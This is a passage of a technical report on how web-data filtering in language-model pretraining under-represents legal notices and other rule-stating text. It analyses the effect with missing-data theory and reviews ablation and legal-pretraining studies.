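Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every page has the same chance of being missing. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random subsets of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. Each lease was as likely to be drawn as each recipe, so the subsets contain both in their original proportions, apart from chance variation.

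Data are missing at random (MAR) if a page's chance of removal depends only on facts that the analyst still has for every page, including the removed ones. A filter that uses only web addresses meets this condition if the developer keeps the full list of addresses. Wettig and colleagues mention, but did not use, a filter that excludes sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub so that developers can add them separately. The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such a filter removes whole sites on purpose. Here it means only that pages at the same address have the same chance of removal, whatever their text.

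Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that an item is missing depends on its own content, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, C4's rule on policy phrases deletes any line that contains "terms of use". A quality classifier also filters by content. It scores each page from its words, so it can keep one page of a website and reject the next.

Let R be 1 if a page stays in the corpus and 0 if it does not. Let T be the page's text and A the facts known about every page. The three cases are then:

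- MCAR: P(R = 1 | A, T) = P(R = 1)
- MAR: P(R = 1 | A, T) = P(R = 1 | A)
- MNAR: P(R = 1 | A, T) still varies with the missing part of T after fixing A

The assumption that data are missing completely at random (MCAR) is convenient but rarely true. In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) compared how well models predict the same sentences in dozens of languages, although some translations were missing. They assumed that the gaps were MCAR and called this a strong assumption. It would fail if, for example, translators tended to skip the hardest sentences.

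### Who is missing the text

Someone who has only the filtered corpus faces the MNAR case, because whether a document was removed depended on its text, and the corpus contains no trace of that text. Suppose one crawl contains 0.2% legal notices and goes through a neutral filter, while another contains 0.6% and goes through a filter that keeps notices at a third of the rate for other text. Both corpora end up with about 0.2% legal notices, and nobody could tell from that figure which filter was biased. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) note in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* that, in general, selection bias can hardly be detected in a study's own data and randomised experiments cannot remove it. For instance, training two models on random halves of a filtered corpus would reveal nothing about what both halves lack.

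The curator who ran the filter still has the raw crawl and the filter's code, so they know the rule that removed the text and can recover it with some storage and computing time. Whether to call this "missing not at random" depends partly on the definition, and statisticians have disagreed about a very similar case. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) recounts an exchange between Heitjan and Diggle about a dataset that happened to have no gaps. Heitjan followed Rubin's original definition of "missing at random", which concerns only the values that are actually missing, so a complete dataset cannot violate it. Diggle considered all the gaps that might have occurred, and objected that a value's chance of being recorded depended on the value. By Rubin's definition, a curator with the whole crawl has no missing-data problem, however strongly the filter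 selects on content.

If a corpus comes from Common Crawl and its developers have published their filtering code, anyone can rerun the filters and see what they removed, because the crawl is public. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that access to a model's weights does not guarantee this.

Text that no crawler fetched is missing for the curator as well as the model. It is probably also missing not at random (MNAR), since companies often keep a contract private because of its contents. The curator cannot correct for the gap by reversing a filtering rule or recover the text from an archive.

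Deduplication fits the scheme less well. Whether a program deletes a lease depends on whether a near-copy exists elsewhere, and Seaman and colleagues point out that definitions written for one unit at a time do not apply when one unit's absence depends on another's values. A recorded count of duplicates is enough to restore exact copies but not near-copies, because the surviving lease does not show whether the deleted ones allowed dogs.

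### How unequal retention changes a share

Suppose rule-stating text makes up a share p of a corpus. A filter keeps a fraction r of it and a fraction q of everything else. For each token in the original corpus, p·r tokens of rule-stating text and (1 − p)·q tokens of other text remain on average. The new share is therefore

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·q)

Legal notices were 0.6% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues filtered. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 5% of them and 15% of all text. Because legal notices are so rare, 15% is also a good estimate of q, the fraction of other text kept. The predicted share of legal notices in the filtered corpus is (0.006 × 0.05) / (0.006 × 0.05 + 0.994 × 0.15) = 0.0003 / 0.1494, or 0.2%, which matches the share they measured.

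Because only the ratio of r to q matters, a much stricter filter that kept 0.5% of legal notices and 1.5% of other text would also leave legal notices at 0.2% of the data, but with a tenth as many tokens of each. Shares before and after filtering therefore show how strongly a filter discriminates against a kind of text, but not how much of that text is left.

The inputs contain some error because a small model assigned the labels. On pages where Llama-3.1-405B was confident of the format, the small model agreed with it 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Even a low error rate can matter for a category this rare. Suppose that text wrongly labelled as legal notices made up 0.1% of the corpus both before and after filtering, and that the classifier missed no real notices. The true shares would then be about 0.5% and 0.1%, a fivefold drop instead of a threefold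 one. If the filter removed the mislabelled text more often than the real notices, the true drop would be smaller than measured.

### A small correlation and a large corpus

Even a selection of 30 billion tokens can misrepresent the corpus it came from. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this error. Let G be 1 for tokens in legal notices and 0 for all others, let R be 1 for tokens the filter keeps and 0 for those it removes, and let f be the fraction it keeps.

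1. The share of legal notices in the kept text is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f.
2. Subtracting the original share, which is the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f.
3. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

The error is therefore

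kept share − original share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being kept and being in a legal notice, and σ is the standard deviation of G. This is pure algebra and needs no assumptions about how the filter works.

For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, f is 0.15, so the middle term is √(0.85/0.15), or 2.38. With p at 0.6%, σ is √(0.006 × 0.994), or 0.077. The error is 0.2% − 0.6%, or −0.004. The correlation is therefore −0.004 / (2.38 × 0.077), or about −0.02.

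A correlation of −0.02 is large for something as rare as a legal notice, though most researchers would dismiss it as negligible. By the limits that Meng gives, even a filter that deleted every legal notice while keeping 15% of all text would produce a correlation of only −0.033. The actual filter's correlation is about two thirds of that.

A random sample of n tokens, drawn one at a time from all over the corpus, has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 0.004 when n is about 370. For estimating the original share of legal notices, 30 billion filtered tokens are therefore about as accurate as 370 random ones. Someone who treated the 30 billion as a random sample would also be far too confident, because the usual formula would give a standard error so small that the true share would lie nearly 10,000 standard errors from the estimate.

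Meng found a similar effect in polling for the 2016 US presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less willing to report their preference, so the correlation between supporting Trump and reporting a preference was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

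The figure of 370 applies only to legal notices, because a dataset's quality depends on the question it is used to answer. Under the same classifier, politics rose only from 7.9% to 8.5% of the text, so the selected text estimates the original share of politics about as accurately as 2,000 random tokens would. Science and technology rose from 4.1% to 15.8%, so for that share the selected text is about as accurate as three random tokens.

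Collecting more text through the same filter would not correct any selection bias the filter introduces. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an AI judge that is biased toward long answers. Collecting more of its judgments gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The paper also lists filtering and deduplication among the steps that can introduce selection bias in pretraining.

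A corpus can badly misrepresent the share of legal notices on the web and still be good material for teaching a language model to predict contracts, since the model isn't trained to estimate that share.

### When next-word predictions change

Suppose a collection contains only leases and blogs, and the words "The tenant" occur equally often in each. The next word is "must" 80% of the time in the leases but only 20% of the time in the blogs, where "The tenant was" and "The tenant said" are more common. A model trained on the whole collection should give "must" a probability of 50% after "The tenant".

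Now suppose a filter keeps 5% of the leases and 15% of the blogs. A quarter of the remaining passages come from leases, so the probability of a duty after "The tenant" falls to 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%. A model trained on the filtered text learns to predict fewer duties after that phrase, although the filter did not alter any document it kept.

If the passage begins "This lease is made between the landlord and the tenant", those words identify the type of document. Blogs then don't contribute to the prediction, so the probability of "must" is 80% with or without the filter. This kind of filtering therefore biases predictions only where the context leaves the type of document uncertain.

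The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. For a next word w and a context c,

P(w | c, kept) = P(w | c) × P(kept | c, w) / P(kept | c)

Filtering changes the prediction only if, in a given context, the next word is related to a passage's chance of being kept. The two are related after "The tenant" because passages that continue with "must" come mostly from leases, and the filter keeps 7% of these passages, compared with 10% of all passages with that context. The share that continue with "must" after filtering is therefore 50% × 7/10, which is again 35%.

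The 80% figure still holds after filtering only if the filter's choice of which leases to keep doesn't depend on how they continue. Suppose it keeps 4% of the leases in which "must" comes next and 9% of the others. It still keeps 5% of leases overall, but the probability of "must" in a document that is obviously a lease falls from 80% to 64%. Real filters may well do this. Page-level rules are more likely to delete bulleted prohibitions than prose, and a classifier that favours questions and answers would tend to keep unusual leases. Retention rates for whole categories, such as the 5% for legal notices, cannot reveal this bias.

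Two studies on other subjects support the distinction. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to a 670-million-token training set, so that two thirds of the training text was scrambled. A model with 330 million parameters trained on this mix predicted normal web text better, on average, than one trained without the scrambled pages. It lost that advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the text is scrambled. Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that language models cope well with a changed mix of inputs, and that the real danger is text that gives wrong continuations for the same input. Their example is a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it.

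In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2024) asked models from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo to fill in the pronoun in sentences like "In 1953, ___ was a teenager". Nothing in these sentences indicates gender, yet the models' choices varied with the date and the place, and model size made little difference. McMilin attributes this to selection in the training data, since a source such as Wikipedia may contain relatively few women from earlier periods. In a simulation with invented data, selecting about 5% of the cases distorted the answers a lot when the input did not determine them, and hardly at all when it did. Neither experiment involved rules, and McMilin inferred the selection from the models' answers rather than observing it in their training data.

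If rules behave the same way, a filter should do less harm when a user pastes in a lease and asks what clause 6 requires than when a user asks for house rules and gives few details. The lease shows the model what kind of text it is dealing with, while the request for house rules leaves the model to fill in more from whatever was common in training.

Filtering also makes data scarce, which is a separate problem. Suppose a model could learn the 80% figure only by counting leases. With 1,000 leases, its estimate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If a filter kept 5% of them, 50 leases would remain and the standard error would rise to about 5.7 points. A larger crawl would reduce this error because more leases would pass the same filter, but it would not correct the fall from 50% to 35%, which depends only on the proportions.

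Language models do more than count, and what they learn from one kind of text can help or interfere with what they learn from another. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified linear model that learns several tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart. With enough capacity, it learns all of them without interference. With too little, it does best by giving up the patterns that contribute least to its total error. A task's contribution grows with its share of the data, so cutting legal notices from 0.6% to 0.2% would make a small model more likely to give them up. In a large enough model, the cut would matter only because it leaves fewer examples to learn from.

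### Correcting for the loss

Survey statisticians often correct for unequal response rates with inverse-probability weighting. They give each respondent a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that such a person responds. In the example of leases and blogs, each surviving lease would count 20 times (1/0.05) and each surviving blog 6.67 times (1/0.15). The two kinds of document would again have equal total weight, and the probability of "must" after "The tenant" would return to 50%.

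The method requires every page to have some chance of being kept. The FineWeb-Edu selection fails this condition because it keeps only pages that score above a cut-off. A legal notice above the cut-off was certain to be kept, and one below it had no chance. The 5% survival rate is an average over these two groups. The correct weight for every surviving notice is therefore 1, which changes nothing, while the deleted notices would need a weight of 1/0. Counting each survivor 20 times would restore the quantity of legal notices, but they would all be the kind that the classifier rates as educational.

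Recording the scores of deleted pages would not solve this. The score determines which pages are missing, so the deleted text would technically be missing at random (MAR) once the scores were recorded, but there would still be no low-scoring text to give extra weight to. A filter that also kept a random 1% of the pages below the cut-off would avoid the problem, since each of those pages could be given a weight of 100.

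Weights can also be wrong when nobody knows a document's true chance of passing the filter. A lease with a 5% chance should count 20 times, but if an analyst estimates the chance at 1%, it counts 100 times. Meng warns that a few such errors can dominate the result. Even correct weights make an estimate depend more heavily on a few documents.

The economist James Heckman developed a correction for cases in which unobserved factors affect both selection and outcome. Heckman, in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (published in 1979), applied it to women's work, where researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. Method Atlas' *Heckman Selection Model*, an online guide, sets out the usual procedure:

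1. Using everyone, including people whose outcome is missing, estimate each person's chance of selection as Φ(z). Here z is a weighted sum of the person's known characteristics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. For each selected person, calculate λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve at z.
3. Include λ as an extra variable in the regression that explains the outcome.

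λ measures how unusual the selected people are likely to be in ways nobody observed. If a group has a 5% chance of selection, those selected lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the group's mean on the hidden factor. If the chance is 15%, the figure is 1.55. The regression estimates how strongly the hidden factor is related to the outcome and removes its effect.

To apply this correction to a filtered corpus, an analyst would need facts about every deleted page, like its address, length and date. They would also have to reduce text to a numerical outcome, such as prohibitions per thousand words, and assume that the hidden factors are normally distributed. Economists also usually look for something that affects selection but not the outcome. A page layout that one extraction tool happens to mishandle might work, though layout may be related to a company's size and therefore to its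 terms. As *Selection Biases in Sociological Data* (1982) argues, every correction of this kind depends on modelling both the selection and the outcome properly.

Few people can benefit from this method, because a curator with the raw crawl can count the prohibitions directly, and an outsider with only the filtered corpus cannot carry out step 1. It might help someone who has the full list of addresses but only the surviving text, though it would only correct the average and would not recover any missing clauses.

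In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (2014), Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl worked out more generally when the original probabilities are recoverable. They represent the causes of selection as a diagram of arrows between variables. For predicting an outcome y from x, biased data alone are enough only if selection is independent of y once x is known. In the lease example, x is the context and y is the next word. Independence holds when the context reveals that the document is a lease and the filter ignores what comes next. It fails when the context is only "The tenant", which doesn't reveal whether the document is a lease.

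Extra data can make up for a failure. Suppose selection is independent of the next word once both the context and the type of document, d, are known. Then

P(w | c) = Σ P(w | c, d, kept) × P(d | c)

where the sum runs over the types of document. The filtered corpus supplies the first term, which is 80% for leases and 20% for blogs. A small random sample of the raw crawl supplies the second, by showing that half the passages with "The tenant" come from leases. Together they give 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The analyst needs enough of the crawl to estimate the mix, but not all the deleted leases.

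The correction fails if the filter also keeps some leases more readily than others. In the case where "must" had fallen to 64% among surviving leases, and assuming an unbiased selection of blogs, the same calculation would give 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 20% = 42%. Detecting the error would require a sample of the deleted leases.

### Under-represented compared with what?

All these calculations treat the proportions in some unfiltered collection as correct. This makes sense for an election survey, because there is a definite set of people whose votes count, but text has no equivalent. The raw web contains whatever people published and crawlers happened to fetch, including spam and many copies of the same privacy policy. Developers never promised to represent it, and a model that reproduced its proportions exactly would probably be worse for most purposes. On this view, if legal notices are "under-represented"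 after filtering, the filter has worked as intended.

The objection is right that the word needs a stated target, since even Meng's election figures depend on one. When Meng changed the population from eligible voters to people who actually voted, keeping the same assumed reporting bias, the 2.3 million answers became equivalent to about 1,156 random ones instead of 400.

Whether a filter keeps too few or too many legal notices can depend on the choice of target. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixes of formats, fitted a statistical model to the results, and searched it to estimate which mixes would give the best results on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. The table compares their estimates for legal notices with the 0.2% that remained after FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The last two targets are invented to show what measurements of reading and of users' requests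 could imply.

| Target | Legal notices in the target | A corpus with 0.2% has |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus before quality filtering | 0.6% | A third of the target |
| Best mix for MMLU | 0.3% | Two thirds |
| Best mix for HellaSwag | 0.2% | About the right amount |
| Best mix for both benchmarks | 0.1% | About twice the target |
| What people read (invented) | 0.02% | Ten times the target |
| What users ask about (invented) | 2% | A tenth |

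Wettig and colleagues caution that the benchmark estimates are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models, and a format as rare as legal notices has little influence on the results. Still, the mix for MMLU raises pages about crime and law from 3.1% to 5.7% while cutting legal notices from 0.6% to 0.3%. Choosing data to improve scores on a test of legal knowledge can apparently favor text about rules without favoring the text that states them.

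Reading time and user requests both have weaknesses as targets for the mix of documents in a corpus. Hardly anyone reads terms of service, but the terms bind people who never read them, so reading time is a poor measure of importance. Requests are closer to what a developer cares about, but if 2% of users ask about contracts, it does not follow that 2% of the corpus should be contracts. Some of those users might get better answers from a model trained on more court opinions and tenants' guides.

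Some findings about a filter do not depend on what the ideal corpus would contain. For example, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept legal notices at about a third of the rate for text in general. Calling legal notices under-represented, however, requires a judgement about what the corpus is for.

The same goes for predictions. The probability of "must" after "The tenant", with no other context, should be 50% or 35% depending on which mix of leases and blogs we want the model to expect, and the filtered mix is not obviously wrong. Once the document is clearly a lease, the proportion of blogs is irrelevant. If leases continue with "must" 80% of the time and a model assigns it 64%, its prediction for leases is wrong. But the correct figure still depends on which leases we count. A model could be accurate for the commercial leases that American companies file with regulators but not for the agreement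 for a rented room in Leeds.

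## What training experiments show about missing kinds of text

A filter that removes leases does harm only if models trained on the remaining text are worse at something. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they train models that differ only in whether the corpus included one kind of text, then give them all the same test. Published ablations have removed medical writing, court opinions, toxic comments and other kinds of text. The effects ranged from no measurable loss to the loss of nearly all knowledge of a subject. They depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers removed the text and how closely the test matched it.

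### Removing one source at a time

The closest study to an experiment on legal text is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which is several years old and used small models of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers sorted the 22 sources of the Pile into nine groups, then trained one model on the whole corpus and nine others that each lacked one group. After teaching every model to answer questions, they tested it on 27 sets of questions and compared the scores of the nine models with those of the model trained on everything. The table gives some of the differences, apparently as percentages.

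| Group removed | Data left | Questions closest to that group | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 91% | No matching questions | −0.6 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 85% | Biomedical: −5.8 | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 87% | Academic: +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia | 98% | Wikipedia: −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Common Crawl | 73% | Web: −6.2 | −4.8 |

The legal group consisted of court filings, judicial opinions and patents, with no separate source of contracts or policies. None of the question sets tested law. The −0.6 therefore measures how much court documents and patents help a model answer questions about other subjects, which seems to be very little.

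The result could also be due to chance, since Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. When they removed a group of chat logs, subtitles and emails that made up about 1% of the data, scores on web questions fell by 3.7 and scores on another category rose by 3.5. So little text seems unlikely to have had such large and opposite effects.

Removing PubMed is the clearest case of a loss on questions that match the removed text, and the biomedical average probably understates that loss. Only one of the four question sets in the average, BioASQ, is specifically about biomedicine. The other three cover school science and also count towards the academic category, which fell by only 1.5. If those three sets also fell by 1.5, BioASQ must have fallen by roughly 19 to produce the biomedical average.

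Other specialties depended more on the general web than on their own sources. Removing Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9, while removing academic papers raised them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover most academic topics. The papers were also a poor match for the questions, because they were mostly research preprints and the questions came mainly from school exams. Removing Common Crawl also took away about twice as much text as removing the papers did.

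If leases are missing from the training data, a model might still learn the rules they contain from advice pages and news stories. But a general benchmark could fail to show a large loss on one narrow skill, as the biomedical average nearly did.

### Filtering out toxic text

Toxicity filters are a closer parallel to the loss of text about rules. They remove text in which people insult and threaten each other, and researchers can then test whether a model trained on the filtered data still recognises an insult or a threat.

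Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely text is to be toxic. They removed everything above a chosen cut-off and trained a model on the rest. They then trained the model further on labelled examples (fine-tuning) to recognise toxic text. The scores below can be read as the percentage chance that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one.

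| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Toxicity up to 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Toxicity up to 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |

The strictest filter roughly halved the models' tendency to produce toxic text, but made them worse at recognising such text. The largest losses were on DynaHate, a set of examples people designed to fool classifiers. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not eliminate these losses.

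The loss of 39% of the training text does not explain this, because recognition improved by 1.8% when Longpre and colleagues applied a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Two sets of results for models trained on unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test, and only the falls of 6.9 and 8.6 points on DynaHate clearly exceed that variation.

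By analogy, a model that has seen few prohibitions might fail to recognise one in unusual wording, even after some training on labelled clauses. The analogy is limited because quality classifiers keep most pages about crime and law, while the strictest toxicity filter probably removed a lot of discussion of insults along with the insults, since Perspective API sometimes flags neutral text. Removing only the most toxic 5% of C4 also had little effect on recognition.

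A low quality score for a kind of text, such as legal notices, is poor evidence that a model trained on the filtered data will misread it. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books and rates PubMed papers poorly. Yet scores on biomedical questions rose by 6.1% when they removed 9% of C4, and were still 1.7% higher than with no filter when they removed 54%. Scores on questions about books fell by 6.7% under the stricter filter, although the classifier rates books highly.

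### Removing a subject wherever it occurs

A more recent experiment removed its target subject much more thoroughly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine while still letting them learn related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared two filters. One discarded whole documents that a classifier labelled medical, and the other labelled individual tokens, so training could skip a medical sentence in a page about something else.

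The largest models trained with these filters scored at about the level of guessing on two medical exams. Their scores in biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably fall. On common health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

Rathi and Radford also measured how well each model predicted medical text. With token filtering, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched one trained with about one thirtieth. Document filtering had less effect because it leaves in medical sentences scattered through other documents. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as an earlier example of a model learning from such fragments. OpenAI trained it on English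 pages, but it picked up some basic French from occasional French quotations on those pages.

Web quality classifiers are much closer to the milder filter. They accept or reject whole pages, so clauses quoted in news stories and court opinions can survive. They also keep a few percent of legal notices, and none is designed to remove rules. Near-total ignorance of obligations is therefore very unlikely. Rules also lack a distinct vocabulary like that of medicine, since they use words like "must" and "may" that occur in all kinds of writing.

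One result contrasts with that of the toxicity experiment. Rathi and Radford could still teach their token-filtered models to refuse medical questions, and these models generalised from that training better than the unfiltered model did. A model can apparently recognise that a question is medical without knowing the answer. A model trained on few contracts might likewise recognise a contract easily but know little about what contracts usually require.

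Later training may not quickly fill a gap left by pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on a sensitive subject from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This filtering did not harm the models' general abilities. When the finished models were then trained on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, they still showed substantial resistance to learning it.

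A developer who wanted to restore contracts would have far more text than that, since the contracts in Pile of Law alone come to 7.2 billion words. But the result suggests that a short round of extra training at the end may be a poor substitute for including the text throughout.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. A tenant who pastes in a lease supplies its terms, so the model does not need to have memorised them. It still needs to understand how the clauses fit together, which is a different ability from using a supplied fact.

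### How much exposure is enough

Most filters reduce rule-stating text without eliminating it, so their effect depends on how learning changes as a kind of text becomes rarer. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that it changed abruptly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies of hundreds of thousands of people, mixed them into web text in different proportions, and tested whether models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

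A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, went from near-zero accuracy at 30% to about 80% at 40%. Longer training did not help much below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

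Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity:

1. Learning a fact lowers the model's average penalty in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training text.
2. The model could use the same capacity to predict ordinary web text better. If the penalty on web text falls with model size M as A·M^(−α), plus a constant, a little more capacity lowers it by about αA·M^(−α−1).
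3. The fact is worth learning only if the first benefit is larger, so the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

Larger models should therefore learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, and the threshold fell as 1/M^1.152, close to the 1/M^1.283 their theory predicted. They found a similar pattern in three families of published models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, where larger models generally answered questions about more obscure subjects. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough proxy for how often a fact appears online.

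FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut the share of legal notices to about a third of what it had been. If every fact in those notices also became a third as frequent, and the measured exponent applied to such facts, a model would need to be about 2.6 times as large to learn the same facts. Developers have already increased model size by far more than that. By this reasoning, the loss should matter most for small models and for rules that were already rare, such as one council's parking bylaw.

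The 25–40% thresholds apply to hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, each a tiny part of the training text. They don't mean that a model needs a corpus that is a quarter contracts, since a standard liability clause can recur across thousands of websites and the difference between "may" and "may not" appears in all kinds of text. Gu and colleagues caution that a varied collection such as Wikipedia may show no sharp threshold overall, because some of its contents are harder to learn than others. Each fact or procedure could still have its own threshold. They saw one for a simple piece of reasoning, calculating the slope of a line between two points, which makes it more plausible that a particular inference about duties could have one too.

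Gu and colleagues' most surprising result was that a model learned more biographies when it trained on fewer of them and saw each one more often. With 1.28 million biographies at a modest share of the mix, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none. When the researchers removed half the biographies and repeated the rest more often, the model learned about 37% of the original set. Deduplication does the reverse to standard clauses by removing repeats and leaving more room for distinct text. This could push some clauses below the frequency a small model needs to learn them, though the most common ones probably still have enough copies.

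Gu and colleagues found that larger models coped better with rare text, while Rathi and Radford found that the harm from filtering grew with model size. Both can be true because a large filtered model can know more than a small filtered one, yet be further behind an unfiltered model of its own size than the small one is. A developer who tested only for absolute ability could therefore see steady improvement in reading contracts and miss a growing loss relative to unfiltered models.

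### Training on more legal text

Other experiments train models on additional legal text. If a general corpus lacks something that models need for legal work, this extra training should help.

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, tested this with BERT, an early language model that learned to fill in hidden words. They pretrained versions of it on 3.4 million American court decisions and compared them with versions trained on Wikipedia and books. In one test, the models had to spot potentially unfair clauses in online companies' terms of service. In another, CaseHOLD, they had to choose which of five summaries of earlier rulings belonged in a passage from a court opinion. The table gives F1 scores.

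| Pretraining | Unfair terms of service | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.722 | 0.613 |
| General text, for twice as long | 0.773 | 0.623 |
| General text, then court decisions | 0.750 | 0.680 |
| Court decisions only, with a legal vocabulary | 0.787 | 0.695 |

Pretraining on court decisions clearly improved scores on CaseHOLD, a test built from court decisions. It made little difference on the terms of service task when the models had trained for equally long. On that task, the model that switched to court decisions halfway scored slightly lower than the one that continued with general text, and the model trained only on court decisions scored slightly higher, but both differences are close to the margin of error.

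This is the best available evidence on whether text about rules can replace text that states them, but it can be interpreted in two opposite ways. Zheng and colleagues note that court decisions may contain little extended contract language. If that is why training on them helped so little, training on actual contracts might help more. Alternatively, terms of service may be close enough to ordinary English that a model needs no special legal training to judge them. Before any fine-tuning, the model whose training had switched to court decisions did worse at this task than ordinary BERT.

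An earlier experiment by Elwany and others, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, supports the second reading. Pretraining BERT on a private collection of legal agreements raised F1 by only 0.4–0.7%. This small gain from adding contracts suggests that removing them would cause a small loss, although the loss could be larger for a model that has seen hardly any.

Legal pretraining also helped more when the models had fewer labelled examples. On CaseHOLD, the gain averaged 17.6 percentage points when Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned with a single example, and it shrank as they added more. Pretraining text matters most when a model hasn't been given examples of the exact task, as is normally the case when someone uses a chatbot to read a contract.

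Legal text remains useful even for models trained on much larger general corpora. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) started with ModernBERT, which had trained on about 500 times as much text as the original BERT. Its base version still scored slightly below the best earlier legal models on two tests, including CaseHOLD. Further training on 8.3 million US court opinions raised its CaseHOLD score from 74.8 to 76.1. Scores on the other tests also rose by about one to three points.

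The larger version of the model became better at completing statements with American legal terms but worse with terms from the European Court of Human Rights. More text from one legal system can evidently displace knowledge of another, so adding American contracts to a corpus could lead a model to apply American law to cases from other legal systems.

Stammbach and Henderson also compared models trained on original and cleaned versions of the court opinions, using 5% of the collection for each. The model trained on the original text was slightly better at sorting Supreme Court opinions by subject. This fits the worry that cleaning removes something useful, but it is weak evidence because the test was preliminary, only one task was reported, and the researchers could not find enough detail about what the cleaning had changed.

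Training on general text as well as legal text can make a model better at legal work. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) adapted a Korean model with 11.5 billion parameters to law. They had about 770 million tokens of legal text, mostly statutes and court precedents, and 1.57 billion tokens of general Korean web pages. The model trained on both did better on most legal tasks, which included drafting complaints and answering legal questions, than one trained on the legal text alone.

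Jang and colleagues tested only one base model. Adding the web pages also tripled the amount of text available, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. Still, general writing seems to teach models things they need for legal tasks, such as how people describe a dispute. The result suggests that a model's legal ability does not simply rise with the proportion of law in its training data.

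They also ran a small experiment with the wording of rules themselves. They fine-tuned one version of the model on questions and answers generated from Korean statutes, and another on the same material plus the relevant legal provisions. Including the provisions raised the score on a 100-question multiple-choice test from 64 to 65 correct answers.

### From medicine and court opinions to rules

Understanding a rule draws on several abilities, and these experiments suggest that filtering would affect them differently. Filtering is most likely to harm knowledge of particular terms. For example, GPL-3.0 requires a dated notice of changes. This is a fact much like someone's birthplace, and a small model may never learn it if the licence and explanations of it are rare enough in the training data.

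Filtering probably does less damage to what a model learns about the logic of permission and prohibition, because phrases like "may not" and "does not have to" appear in manuals, news stories and novels, which filters leave in large numbers. The toxicity results are a reason for some caution, because those models were also trained on plenty of ordinary English and still misjudged the hardest examples. Rules have hard cases too, such as an exception to an exception, or a duty stated without "must" or "shall".

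A suitable test would have to measure whether a model can tell who owes what to whom. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) presents one built from 23 leases. Annotators labelled each sentence from the point of view of a particular party. "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant but an entitlement for the landlord, so a model that only associates "shall" with duties would mislabel it for the landlord.

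None of these training experiments varied the share of contracts, policies or statutes in a pretraining corpus and then tested the resulting models this way. The results make it plausible that filtering causes models, especially small ones, to lose rare, specific knowledge, but they don't show whether it weakens a model's understanding of obligation itself.

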